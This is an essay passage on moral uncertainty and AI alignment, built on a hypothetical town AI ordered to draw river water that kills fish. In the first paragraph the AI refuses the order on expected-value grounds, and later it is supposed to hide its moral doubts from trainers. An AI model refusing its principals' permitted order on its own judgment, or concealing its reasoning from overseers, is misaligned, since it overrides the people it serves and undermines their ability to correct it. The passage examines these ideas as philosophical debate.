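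Suppose the town orders its AI to draw water from a river, and doing so will kill the fish. The AI is 95% sure that this is acceptable and has a value of 1, but it gives a 5% chance to a moral theory on which the value is −100. The expected value is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so an AI that weighs its own moral uncertainty this way will refuse.

This depends on the AI caring about what is objectively right. If it wanted only what the town wants, it could believe in moral realism and still draw the water, as Hume would expect. The argument explicitly assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. That is plausible for language models, which learn from human moral writing and are trained to behave ethically. But the argument requires complete alignment, which is a high standard. Intent alignment requires only that the AI try to do what is wanted of it, as a civil servant can try to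 carry out a policy while doubting that it is right.

The more troubling part of the argument is that training an AI to be more obedient could make its beliefs less reliable, at least about values. If developers penalise an AI whenever its philosophical reasoning leads it to question its instructions, it may learn to reason badly about values or to hide its doubts. It might adopt the view that there are no moral truths simply because that view causes the least trouble in training. According to the argument, an AI wiser than its overseers would also often have to accept corrections it could see were mistaken.

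One reply proposed dividing the work among a system that does philosophy but has no interests of its own, systems that plan on behalf of people or institutions, and tools that just follow instructions. Its author wasn't sure this would remove the conflict. The philosophy system could tell the town council that killing the fish was wrong, but the pumps would keep running until the council decided to believe it.
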